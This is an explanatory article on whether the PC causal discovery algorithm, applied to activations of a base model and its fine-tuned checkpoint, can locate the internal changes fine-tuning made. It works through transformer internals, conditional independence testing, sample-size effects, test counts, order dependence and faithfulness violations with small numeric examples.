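# Can the PC algorithm locate what fine-tuning changed inside a neural network?

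## Checkpoints, causal graphs and conditional independence

The PC algorithm infers a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities directly influence which others, from observations alone. It works by testing which variables in a dataset become independent of each other given the values of some others. It is named after the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. People mostly run it on data about genes, economies or patients.

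Developers first train a large language model on bulk text, which produces a *base model*. They seldom release only this version. They usually *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective body of data so that it follows instructions, for example, or writes better code. One proposal for finding what fine-tuning changed inside the network is to record the internal activity of both versions, run a causal discovery method such as PC on each recording, and compare the resulting graphs. Judging that proposal requires vocabulary from two fields, the study of network internals and the statistics of cause and effect.

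### Inside a checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is one saved set of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The base model and its fine-tuned version are two different checkpoints. Most language models are transformers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how a transformer computes. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers that the layers compute are *activations*, which change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same.

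Each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it twice. The first addition comes from *attention heads*, which operate in parallel: each head computes how strongly one position should draw on the others, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents. The second comes from a *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), which handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the *MLP neurons*. Written out, the stream after layer L is

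h(L) = h(0) + Σₖ [Attnₖ + MLPₖ], with k running from 1 to L,

where h(0) represents the input tokens. Since the stream is a plain sum, the output of an early head reaches every later layer and need not pass through the layers between. That makes for a lot of possible connections. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads has 156 heads and MLP blocks, and its wiring directly connects 11,298 pairs of them.

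Drawing a causal graph requires choosing its variables. A *unit* is any internal quantity the analyst treats as one variable, such as a neuron, a head's output or a learned feature. Barez and colleagues note that neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a *feature*. Features tend to be easier to interpret than neurons, though Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may be non-causal or illusory.

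Single coordinates of the residual stream are probably a worse choice than either. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons natural units of the computation. The residual stream has no comparable special axes. If its axes were all rotated and the matrices adjusted to match, the network would compute the same thing, but the correlations among the coordinates would change, and so would any graph built from them.

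Comparing two checkpoints also requires the same units in both. A neuron can be located by its layer and index, such as neuron 512 of layer 8, before and after fine-tuning. Features have no such index, and feature dictionaries learned separately on the two checkpoints may not match. This is one motive for crosscoders, which are dictionaries learned on both checkpoints at once.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

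Fine-tuning replaces each weight matrix W with W + ΔW, which has the same shape. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes both full fine-tuning, which lets every entry of ΔW vary, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes W and learns ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. LoRA uses fewer computing resources.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured seven pairs of released base and instruction-tuned models and found that the updates were small, at 1 to 13% of the size of the weights. The updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones. When Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on example answers, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's squared size, compared with 0.6% for random noise, and most of the rest lay in the tail.

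How many weights change seems to depend on the training method. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, which trains on scores or preferences instead of answers to copy. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning, which does train on answers to copy, left only 6 to 15% unchanged. Rounding may account for some of the unchanged weights after reinforcement learning. Released models usually store weights in a 16-bit format, and training that keeps them in that format rounds small updates away. In Altaf's first runs, which trained in 16-bit, rounding alone left 77 to 98% of the weights unchanged.

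For localisation, it matters more where the altered weights lie. Mukherjee and colleagues found them in nearly every layer and every matrix, with only the layer-normalisation parameters largely spared. Even in the sparsest case, where 96% of weights were unchanged, a neuron with 4,096 incoming weights would have about 160 altered ones if the changes were evenly spread. A unit's *mechanism* is the function that computes it from its direct causes. On a strict reading, then, fine-tuning changes the mechanism of practically every unit, so a list of changed units is useful only if it is limited to changes large enough to matter.

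The effects of an update show in a model's activations, and weights alone are not enough to identify them. Altaf added a random update to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, matching the size of its real update. Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 59.5% to between 4 and 6%, whereas the real update raises it to 64.5%. Altaf also trained one model on preference data and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped. On held-out pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time and the second was at chance, yet the two updates had the same size and nearly the same spectrum. Comparing the signed directions of the updates distinguished them but did not show what either model had learned.

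### Graphs and the independences they imply

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give the standard definitions. A *structural causal model* computes each variable by a rule of the form

X := f(parents of X, U).

The parents are the direct causes of X, U is a noise term for whatever the model leaves out, and f is the mechanism. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. If no path along the arrows returns to its starting point, the graph is a *directed acyclic graph* (DAG). An *intervention* replaces one rule with a constant, such as X := 3, and leaves the others unchanged. X has a causal effect on Y if setting X to different values changes the distribution of Y.

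A transformer processing a prompt fits this description unusually well. It computes its units in a fixed order, so there are no cycles. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that neural networks are "completely closed and controlled systems". An experimenter can read and overwrite any activation, which no geneticist can do with a cell. The description fits less well when it comes to noise, because a given prompt fixes every activation, so all the variation in the data comes from the choice of prompts.

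What links such a graph to data is the *Markov condition*: given its parents, each variable is independent of everything that is not downstream of it. The condition holds whenever the noise terms are independent of one another. Its consequences for any two variables can be read from the graph by a rule called *d-separation*. Consider a path between X and Z, meaning any chain of edges that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. A variable on the path is a *collider* if both neighbouring arrows point into it. A set S of other variables blocks the path in either of two cases:

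- S contains some variable on the path that is not a collider.
- The path has a collider, and S contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it.

If S blocks every path between X and Z, it d-separates them. The Markov condition then guarantees that X and Z are *conditionally independent* given S, meaning that once S is known, learning one gives no further information about the other.

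The usual test statistic is the *partial correlation*, the correlation left between two variables after subtracting from each its best linear prediction from the variables in S. With a single variable Y in S, the formula that Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, use becomes

ρ(X,Z | Y) = [ρ(X,Z) − ρ(X,Y) ρ(Y,Z)] / √[(1 − ρ(X,Y)²)(1 − ρ(Y,Z)²)].

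Three small graphs show how it behaves. In each, a variable is the plain sum of its parents plus independent noise of variance 1.

In the chain X → Y → Z, an early neuron X feeds a neuron Y, which feeds a later neuron Z. The correlation between X and Z is 0.58, which is the product of the two correlations along the chain (0.71 and 0.82), so the partial correlation of X and Z given Y is zero.

In a **fork** (X ← Y → Z), Y might track how French a prompt is, and two later neurons, X and Z, might both respond to Y. X and Z might then correlate at 0.5 although neither affects the other. Conditioning on Y again removes the correlation.

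In the **collider** X → Y ← Z, X tracks French, Z tracks computer code, and Y adds them up. X and Z are uncorrelated across the prompts, but their partial correlation given Y is −0.5, because if Y is high and the prompt is not French, it is probably code.

The chain and the fork imply the same independence, so no amount of observational data can distinguish them, while the collider implies a different one. Two cautions apply even in these toy cases. Kalisch and Bühlmann state that zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian. A sparse feature is far from Gaussian, since it is zero on most prompts by design. Also, the Markov condition only lets us infer independences in the data from the graph. Inferring the graph from the data requires the converse assumption, *faithfulness*, which says that the data contain no independences beyond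 those the graph implies.

### Three meanings of "internal dependency"

The claim that fine-tuning changed a network's internal dependencies is ambiguous, because "dependencies" can mean several things, for which neuroscientists have long had separate names. *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* lists structural, functional and effective connectivity. Structural connectivity is the anatomical wiring. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define functional connectivity as statistical dependence between two neuronal systems, and effective connectivity as the influence that one exerts over another. In a transformer, structural connectivity corresponds to a link that the architecture allows, functional connectivity to a statistical association between two units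 over a set of prompts, and effective connectivity to a causal effect of one unit on another.

Two parts of a network can be connected or associated without one affecting the other. *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* makes the point about connections in brains, where anatomy constrains effective connectivity without determining it. The same holds for neural networks. The architecture lets an early head feed a late neuron, but the head has no direct effect on the neuron if the neuron's incoming weights are at right angles to everything the head adds to the residual stream. Association without effect is also possible. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z, by first computing x + y at one internal location. Activations at that location may correlate with z, for instance if the inputs tend to rise together, but the location plays no part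 in passing z to the output.

Fine-tuning normally does not change the architectural links, because W + ΔW has the same shape as W. It changes causal effects by changing the weights behind them. It also changes associations, and can do so even between two units whose direct connection stays the same. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise each have variance 1. The correlation between X and Y is 0.71. If fine-tuning changes something upstream that doubles the standard deviation of X, the correlation rises to 0.89, although the effect of X on Y is unchanged. Different prompts could produce the same rise without any change in the weights, so both checkpoints have to run on the same prompts for the comparison to be meaningful.

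### Which unit, which edge, how much

"Locating" a change can also mean more than one thing. In *iSCAN*, a method for comparing causal systems, Chen, Bello and colleagues (2023) call a variable a *shifted node* if its mechanism differs between two datasets, and an arrow a *structurally shifted edge* if it exists in only one of the two systems. In their opening example, which has five variables, X₅ switches from depending on X₄ to depending on X₃. X₃ keeps its single parent, X₁, but depends on it through a different function. Both X₃ and X₅ are shifted nodes, but a list of the arrows that appear or disappear would miss the change at X₃.

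A change can be localised at three levels of detail. The coarsest identifies the units whose mechanism changed. The next identifies the edge, meaning which input to the unit now counts for more or less. The finest adds the size of the change, which is needed to separate the changes worth knowing about from the rest, because fine-tuning moves nearly every mechanism a little. A *difference graph* can record the last two levels, since its edges mark the causal effects that differ between two systems in presence or strength. *Constraint-based difference graph discovery in a linear setting* (2026) requires the two systems to share one causal ordering, so that no arrow reverses. This is a substantive assumption in many fields, but two checkpoints of one transformer satisfy it by construction.

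*Causal reasoning in difference graphs* (Assaad, 2024) distinguishes direct causal changes from total ones. Suppose A feeds B, B feeds C, and fine-tuning doubles the strength of B → C. The total effect of A on C also doubles, though neither A nor its outgoing edge has changed. An experiment that measures only total effects on the output would therefore flag A as well as B.

Conclusions about how much fine-tuning changed a network can depend on whether one compares nodes or edges. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic and related tasks. At successive checkpoints they extracted a *circuit*, the subnetwork that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task, by scoring each edge by its estimated influence on the loss and keeping the top 5%. From one checkpoint to the next, the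 share of edges that entered or left the circuit was two to three times the share of nodes. Part of that gap may come from the counting method, since a node can stay in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, and an edge that enters the circuit has only crossed a score cutoff. Still, the circuit would have looked fairly stable to an analyst comparing nodes and substantially rewired to one comparing edges.

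The PC algorithm relies on tests of conditional independence, which detect only associations. The question is whether these tests, applied to activations from a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompts, can identify each edge whose direct causal effect differs between the two models, and the size of the difference.

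## How the PC algorithm builds a graph

The PC algorithm begins with the complete graph, which has an edge between every pair of units. It deletes the edge between two units when it finds that they are independent conditional on some set of other units. Colombo and Maathuis (2014), in *Order-Independent Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning*, divide the algorithm into three steps: find the *skeleton*, which is the causal graph without its arrowheads, through these deletions; orient the colliders; then orient any other edges whose directions follow from those colliders.

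### Finding the skeleton

If the data satisfy both the Markov condition and faithfulness, two units lack an edge exactly when some set of other units makes them independent. Testing every pair given every possible set would find the missing edges, but with 20 units each pair has 2¹⁸ = 262,144 such sets. PC usually runs far fewer tests, because when two units have no edge between them, the parents of one or the other are always enough to separate them. Parents are neighbours, so PC only has to condition on sets of neighbours. The true neighbours are unknown at the start, but PC begins with an edge between every pair and, as long as its tests are right, removes only edges that do not belong, so a unit's current neighbours always include its true ones.

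The search goes through levels, each with larger conditioning sets than the last:

1. At level 0, PC tests every pair without conditioning on anything and deletes the edge if the two units are independent.
2. At level 1, it takes each remaining edge X–Y and tests X and Y given each single neighbour of X, and then each single neighbour of Y.
3. At level 2 it conditions on pairs of neighbours, at level 3 on triples, and so on, until no unit has enough neighbours left to fill a conditioning set.

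When PC deletes an edge, it stores the *separating set*, which is the set of variables it conditioned on when the test found independence. PC keeps an edge only if every test it runs on the two connected variables finds dependence.

This example has four units with the true graph A → C ← B and C → D. A, B and C form the collider from the earlier example, with A tracking French and B tracking code. D is a later neuron that responds to C. Each unit is again the sum of its parents plus independent noise of variance 1. We assume for now that every test result is correct. PC runs the following tests, which come in pairs because A and B play the same role.

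| Level | Test | Partial correlation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A–B | 0 | delete, store the empty set |
| 0 | A–C and B–C | 0.58 | keep |
| 0 | A–D and B–D | 0.50 | keep |
| 0 | C–D | 0.87 | keep |
| 1 | A–D given C, and B–D given C | 0 | delete both, store {C} |
| 1 | A–C given D, and B–C given D | 0.33 | keep |
| 1 | A–C given B, and B–C given A | 0.71 | keep |
| 1 | C–D given A, and C–D given B | 0.82 | keep |
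| 2 | A–C given B and D, and B–C given A and D | 0.50 | keep |
| 2 | C–D given A and B | 0.71 | keep |

A and D correlate at 0.5, as strongly as many real connections, but the correlation runs entirely through C and disappears once C is known. Level 2 removes no edges. Level 3 would require a unit with four neighbours, and C has only three, so the search stops with the skeleton A–C, B–C, C–D. The search takes 17 different tests, compared with 24 for an exhaustive search.

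The A–C edge is genuine, but its partial correlation ranges from 0.33 to 0.71 depending on the conditioning set. PC deletes an edge if even one test finds apparent independence, so the smallest value, 0.33, determines whether PC can detect the edge in real data.

### Orienting the edges

PC next looks at every triple X–Y–Z in which X and Z are not adjacent, and checks whether Y is in the separating set it stored for X and Z. By d-separation, no set that separates X and Z can contain Y if Y is a collider, and every such set must contain Y if it is not. PC therefore makes Y a collider exactly when the stored set does not contain it.

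The example has three such triples. For A–C–B the stored set is empty, so C is a collider and PC draws A → C ← B. For A–C–D and B–C–D the stored set is {C}, so C is not a collider on either path.

That leaves C–D without a direction. If the arrow ran from D to C, then C would be a collider between A and D, which the stored set has already ruled out. The arrow must run C → D. This is an application of R1, the first of three propagation rules that usually carry Christopher Meek's name:

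- R1: if X → Y and Y–Z, and X and Z are not adjacent, then Y → Z. The opposite arrow would create a new collider.
- R2: if X → Y → Z and X–Z, then X → Z. The opposite arrow would close a cycle.
- R3: if X–Z, X–Y → Z and X–W → Z, and Y and W are not adjacent, then X → Z. With the opposite arrow, avoiding a cycle would force both Y → X and W → X, and X would become a new collider.

PC repeats the rules until none applies. Meek (2013, first published in 1995) proved in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* that the rules are sound and complete. If the skeleton and colliders are correct, the rules never orient an edge wrongly, and they find every direction that the independences determine.

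The independences often do not determine the direction of every edge. In the example, PC recovers C → D only because B exists. Without B, the true graph is the chain A → C → D, which independence tests cannot distinguish from a fork or a reversed chain, so PC leaves both edges undirected. In general, by a theorem of Verma and Pearl that Meek cites, two directed acyclic graphs imply the same independences if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same colliders between non-adjacent units. Such graphs form a *Markov equivalence class*, which PC outputs as a single graph. An edge in this graph is an arrow if it has the same direction in every member of the class, and a plain edge if its direction differs between members.

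This ambiguity is a serious limitation in genetics but matters much less in a transformer, where the order of computation already gives the direction of every possible edge and only the skeleton remains to be found. The skeleton is also more dependable than the edge directions PC infers. Kalisch and Bühlmann note that all the statistical inference happens in the skeleton search, and that the orientation step is more sensitive to errors made there.

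PC comes with a guarantee, which Colombo and Maathuis restate: if the distribution is faithful to a directed acyclic graph and every test gives the right answer, the output is exactly the equivalence class of that graph. The variables must also include every common cause of any two of them. Khamseh, in *Methods for Causal Inference*, gives the example of smoking, which causes both yellow teeth and lung cancer; an analyst who leaves smoking out will find an edge between the other two. (A relative of PC called FCI drops this requirement.)

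When the conditions fail, the result can depend on the version of PC. One separating set for a pair may contain Y while another does not, which gives conflicting evidence about whether Y is a collider. *A General Framework on Conditions for Constraint-based Causal Learning* (Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, 2024) describes three ways of handling the conflict. One version marks Y as a collider only if none of the separating sets contain it, another does so unless all of them contain it, and a third leaves the mixed cases unoriented, as conservative PC does. All three give the same graph under faithfulness.

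### The Fisher z test and the choice of sample size

With real data, PC has to decide whether an estimated partial correlation r is close enough to zero to count as zero. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, report that the default in most software for continuous data is Fisher's z test. It first transforms r,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

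and declares the two units dependent if

√(n − |S| − 3) · |z| > Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2).

Here n is the number of samples, |S| is the number of units in the conditioning set, α is the significance level and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. At α = 0.01, the right-hand side is 2.58. For small correlations, z nearly equals r, so PC keeps an edge when |r| exceeds roughly 2.58/√n. That cut-off is about 0.26 with 100 samples, 0.026 with 10,000 and 0.0026 with a million.

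PC treats a non-significant test result as evidence of independence and deletes the edge, although in most statistics such a result is inconclusive. It therefore tends to lose weak connections when the sample is small and keeps almost every edge when the sample is very large.

The density of the graph depends partly on how many samples the analyst chooses to use. Anyone with a copy of the model can record a million activations, whereas a geneticist's sample size is usually limited by the laboratory's budget. Suppose the partial correlation between two units is 0.01, which means that one accounts for 0.01% of the variance left in the other. With 10,000 samples, a single test at the 1% level would delete the edge about 94% of the time. With a million, it would almost never do so. Trained networks probably contain many dependencies of about this size. If so, the graph will keep gaining edges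 as the analyst collects more data, and two graphs built from the same checkpoint could differ a good deal if they used different numbers of samples.

The other setting is α. Colombo and Maathuis treat it as a tuning parameter, because PC runs so many tests that α no longer describes the error rate of the finished graph. Kalisch and Bühlmann tried eight values on simulated data with 7 to 100 variables and 30 to 30,000 samples, and got the most accurate graphs on average with α between 0.005 and 0.01. They add that α should shrink towards zero as n grows. Their proof that PC eventually finds the right graph uses

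α = 2[1 − Φ(√n · c/2)],

where c is a lower bound on the size of the non-zero partial correlations. Substituting this into the test cancels most of the dependence on n and leaves a cut-off of about c/2, however large the sample. In other words, the theory calls for a fixed threshold on the size of the partial correlation. Nobody knows c for a language model, but an analyst could at least choose the smallest partial correlation worth keeping and report it. Conventional significance levels are a poor way of expressing that choice: to hold the cut-off at 0.026 with a million samples, α would have to be below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

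This arithmetic assumes that the samples are independent, but tokens from one text are not. They share a language, a subject and an author, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, an analyst might collect 10,000 tokens by taking 100 from each of 100 texts. If one feature tracks a text's language and an unrelated feature tracks its format, each holds one value throughout a text, so the data contain only 100 independent observations of the pair. The sampling error of their correlation is then about 0.1, ten times what the test assumes, and the correlation would exceed the 0.026 cut-off about 80% of the time instead of 1%. Taking one token from each text avoids the problem but requires running the model on many more texts.

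Fisher's test also detects only linear dependence. If X is symmetric around zero and a later unit computes |X|, the two are uncorrelated, and PC will delete the edge between them at level 0. Averin and colleagues point out that such errors can persist even with unlimited samples. More flexible tests are much slower. The best-known kernel test can detect many kinds of nonlinear dependence, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of samples, so one test with 10,000 samples takes on the order of 10¹² operations. Once the covariance matrix is available, the running time of Fisher's test depends only on the size of the conditioning set. That makes it the obvious choice for large sets of activations, even though activations fit its assumptions badly.

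### How the number of tests grows

Level 0 takes little compute. It requires p(p − 1)/2 tests for p units, or 12,090 for the 156 heads and MLP blocks of a twelve-layer transformer (assuming one number can summarise each) and 499,500 for a thousand neurons. The compute needed for later levels depends mainly on how many neighbours each unit has.

The edges that belong in the graph require the most tests, because PC accepts an edge only after testing it conditional on every subset of the neighbours. If a unit has d neighbours, each of its edges must pass a test for each of the 2^(d−1) subsets of the other neighbours, which means 16 tests with five neighbours and 524,288 with twenty. Kalisch and Bühlmann give a worst-case bound of order p^q, where q is the largest number of neighbours that any unit has.

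The PC algorithm can search sparse graphs in a reasonable time. On a desktop processor of the mid-2000s, Kalisch and Bühlmann's program took about a second and a half for 100 variables with an average of two neighbours each, and about 25 minutes for 1,000 variables with an average of eight. Those runs used 1,000 samples, which puts the cut-off at about 0.08. With a million samples, far weaker edges would survive the early levels, and every surviving edge adds to the conditioning sets to be tested at the next level. More data therefore makes the search slower, even though each test takes the same time.

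A transformer could easily exceed these limits. The last MLP block in the twelve-layer model can receive input from all 155 other units. If all of those links carried a detectable effect, PC would have to test each one given 2¹⁵⁴ sets, or about 2 × 10⁴⁶. The search is feasible only if most of the possible links carry no measurable effect, or if the analyst first picks a small group of units. Capping the size of the conditioning sets also helps, and the *PC* entry in the manual for Tetrad, a widely used causal discovery package, lists this option. But a cap leaves false edges. Separating two units that have five separate common causes takes a conditioning set of at least five, so a search that stops at three will keep an edge between them.

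Some of this testing is unavoidable for any method that starts from independence tests alone. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) presents an algorithm that needs far fewer tests than PC on many graphs. The number of tests it needs depends on s, the size of the largest group of units that are all linked to one another by edges the equivalence class leaves undirected. The paper also proves that no method of this kind can guarantee the right class with fewer than 2ˢ − s − 1 tests. For 20 units all linked to one another, s is 20 and the minimum is 1,048,555 tests.

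If the causal order is known, each pair of units needs only one test. The earlier unit has an edge to the later one exactly when the two are dependent given everything else that precedes the later one. Twenty units therefore take 190 tests. According to Franquesa Monés and colleagues, the main difficulty in causal discovery is learning which variables come before which, and a transformer's architecture already supplies most of that information. When analysts run standard PC on activations, most of the computation goes to searching for separating sets that they could have written down from the architecture.

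### Why the order of the tests matters

If every test is right, the order in which PC tests the pairs does not affect the graph. With real data some tests are wrong, and the order can then change the result. This is because PC deletes an edge as soon as a test finds its two variables independent, and each deletion changes the neighbours from which PC draws later conditioning sets.

Colombo and Maathuis give a five-variable example in which one wrong test result causes either one or two mistakes in the graph, depending on which pair PC tests first. In the true graph, X₂ and X₄ have no edge between them, and the set {X₁, X₃} separates them. X₃ and X₄ do have an edge, but a test wrongly finds them independent given {X₁, X₅}. If PC takes X₂ and X₄ first, it correctly deletes their edge and then wrongly deletes X₃–X₄. If it takes X₃ and X₄ first, it wrongly deletes their edge, so X₃ no longer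 counts as a neighbour of X₄. PC then never tests X₂ and X₄ given {X₁, X₃}, so it also keeps the false edge between them.

The order of the variables can have a large effect on the graph. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run found roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 of these appeared under every ordering, while about 2,000 appeared in half of the orderings or fewer. They also used the graphs to predict which genes would have large effects when knocked out. The predictions from some orderings were much better than those from a previously published analysis of the same data, while others were no better than guessing.

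Their remedy, *PC-stable*, computes every unit's list of neighbours at the start of a level and keeps the lists fixed until the level ends. A deletion then has no effect on the other tests at that level, and the skeleton no longer depends on the ordering. The fixed lists are longer, so PC-stable may run more tests, but the tests within a level can run in parallel. All six general-purpose libraries that Averin and colleagues compared now offer PC-stable.

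The yeast data are close to a worst case for order-dependence, with 85 times as many variables as samples. Colombo and Maathuis call order-dependence a minor issue when there are few variables. An analyst with 100 units and 100,000 independent prompts would get fewer random errors. But a larger sample does not reduce errors from nonlinear relations or correlated tokens, so PC-stable is still the sensible default.

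The separating sets that PC stores can still depend on the order of the variables, and so can the colliders it infers from them. Deletions at one level also still affect the next level. If fine-tuning pushes a single partial correlation below the cut-off at level 1, the lists of neighbours at level 2 change, and PC may then keep or delete edges between units whose own connection did not change.

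## Adjacency-faithfulness, orientation-faithfulness and near violations

PC deletes an edge after a single finding of independence, so it wrongly removes the edge between two linked units that happen to be independent. Faithfulness, the assumption that the true graph implies every independence in the data, rules this out.

Interpretability researchers use "faithful" in another sense, for a circuit that reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off or replaced. A circuit can be faithful in this sense even if the model's activations violate faithfulness in the causal sense.

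### What each step of PC assumes

*Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes, 2006) isolates two consequences of faithfulness. The first, *adjacency-faithfulness*, is that two units joined by an edge are dependent given every subset of the other units. The skeleton search relies on this because it treats any independence as proof that there is no edge.

*Orientation-faithfulness* concerns triples X–Y–Z in which X and Z each have an edge to Y but not to each other. Its requirement depends on the arrows:

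- If Y is a collider (X → Y ← Z), X and Z are dependent given every set that contains Y.
- If Y is not a collider, X and Z are dependent given every set that leaves Y out.

The collider step relies on this assumption, because it looks only at the one separating set that the skeleton search stored.

Together, these two conditions are weaker than full faithfulness, but they are all PC needs. In *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes give the example of a chain X → Y → Z → W in which the influence of X does not reach W. X and W are then independent, although the graph does not imply it. PC still returns the right skeleton and colliders, because there is no edge between X and W for it to remove by mistake, and X and W are not the two ends of a triple.

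For a transformer, adjacency-faithfulness is the more important of the two, because the order of computation leaves only the skeleton to be found.

### Testing orientation-faithfulness

Ramsey and colleagues observed that orientation-faithfulness can be tested if adjacency-faithfulness holds, even though the true graph is unknown. The skeleton and the list of unshielded triples (X, Y, Z) are then correct. In each triple, either the parents of X or the parents of Z separate X from Z, and that separating set excludes Y exactly when Y is a collider. If orientation-faithfulness is violated, there is also a separating set that includes Y when Y is a collider, or excludes it when Y is not. An analyst can therefore detect the violation by finding that Y belongs to some separating sets but not others, without knowing which way the arrows point.

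Zhang and Spirtes borrow an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott. A dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so the terrorist presses the detonator with the left. The bite affects which hand presses the button, and pressing the button affects whether the bomb explodes, but the bite makes no difference to the explosion. The bite and the explosion are independent both unconditionally and given the hand. PC stops testing the pair once it finds the unconditional independence, and then makes the choice of hand a collider, as if the explosion had influenced it. The same pattern could occur in a network if X only moves Y between values below the threshold at which Z responds. X then affects Y and Y affects Z, but X has no effect on Z.

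Ramsey and colleagues propose Conservative PC, which keeps PC's skeleton search but replaces the collider step. For each triple, it tests again whether X and Z are independent, given every subset of X's neighbours and every subset of Z's neighbours. It makes Y a collider if no set that separates X and Z contains Y, and a non-collider if every such set does. If only some do, it marks the triple as ambiguous. If the tests are correct and adjacency-faithfulness holds, every arrow it draws is correct.

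The extra tests also help when faithfulness holds but only just. Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *How PC-based Methods Err*, consider a chain X → Y → Z in which both coefficients are 0.2 and each noise term has variance 1. X and Z correlate at only 0.04. With 1,000 samples, Fisher's test at the 1% level would miss that correlation about nine times in ten. PC would then delete the edge X–Z, as it should, but store the empty set and draw X → Y ← Z. It would never test X and Z given Y, so nothing in its own results would reveal the mistake. Conservative PC would run that test, find independence again and mark the triple. (Faltenbacher and colleagues report that PC misses the correlation in most simulations even with 10,000 samples. That would take a stricter test, since Fisher's at the 1% level would then miss it only about one time in ten.)

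Ramsey and colleagues compared PC with Conservative PC on random linear models with 5 to 100 variables and 1,000 samples. Most coefficients were between 0.5 and 1.5 in size, but 5% were below 0.001, to create near violations. Conservative PC added far fewer false arrowheads than PC, missed about as many true ones and took only slightly longer. But its output was less informative, because it marked about 30% of triples as ambiguous in the sparser graphs and about 40% in the denser ones.

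PC can also succeed when faithfulness fails, and Teh and colleagues work out exactly when. They assume adjacency-faithfulness and derive a necessary and sufficient condition for each version of the collider rule:

- The version that draws a collider only if no separating set contains Y is correct exactly when, in the true graph, the colliders are the triples for which no separating set contains Y.
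- The version that draws a collider unless every separating set contains Y is correct exactly when the non-colliders are the triples for which every separating set contains Y.
- Conservative PC is correct, in the sense of identifying a single equivalence class, under a condition with two parts. Every triple must have some separating set that matches its true type, and all the graphs for which this holds must be equivalent.

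None of these conditions implies another, so no version is safest in every case. To check the result on data, Teh and colleagues simulated two independent causes, X₁ and X₂, with two effects:

X₃ = 2X₁ − 3X₂ + noise, X₄ = 3X₁ + 2X₂ + noise.

The shared causes' contributions to the covariance of X₃ and X₄ cancel (2 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 0), so X₃ and X₄ are independent even though the graph does not imply it. With 10,000 samples per run, the first version still found the right equivalence class in 97% of runs, and conservative PC did so in 95%.

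An unfaithful independence is also harmless if the algorithm never tests for it. Franquesa Monés and colleagues construct a case in which the only violation is that X₀ and X₁ are independent given X₂ and X₃. Their algorithm identifies X₃ early as downstream of the others, leaves it out of later conditioning sets and recovers the right graph.

### Two paths that cancel

Neither conservative PC nor the conditions of Teh and colleagues help if adjacency-faithfulness fails. The simplest failure takes three units. Suppose X₁ affects X₂ with coefficient a = 0.5, X₂ affects X₃ with coefficient b = 0.8, and X₁ also affects X₃ directly with coefficient c = −0.4. Each unit has its own independent noise of variance 1:

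X₁ = ε₁

X₂ = 0.5X₁ + ε₂

X₃ = −0.4X₁ + 0.8X₂ + ε₃

The path through X₂ contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the covariance of X₁ and X₃, and the direct edge contributes −0.4, so the covariance is zero. In *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) derive a polynomial in the coefficients for each correlation in this graph, and the correlation is zero exactly when its polynomial is zero.

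| Pair | Given | Polynomial (up to sign) | Correlation here | What PC does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | nothing | a | 0.45 | keeps the edge |
| X₂, X₃ | nothing | b + ac + a²b | 0.56 | keeps the edge |
| X₁, X₃ | nothing | c + ab | 0 | deletes the edge, stores the empty set |
| X₁, X₂ | X₃ | a − bc | 0.54 | keeps the edge |
| X₂, X₃ | X₁ | b | 0.62 | keeps the edge |
| X₁, X₃ | X₂ | c | −0.34 | never runs this test |

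PC deletes X₁–X₃ at level 0, although the edge is real. This leaves the triple X₁–X₂–X₃, which PC orients as X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ because the separating set stored for X₁ and X₃ does not contain X₂. Even though every test result is correct, the output lacks one edge and has another pointing backwards.

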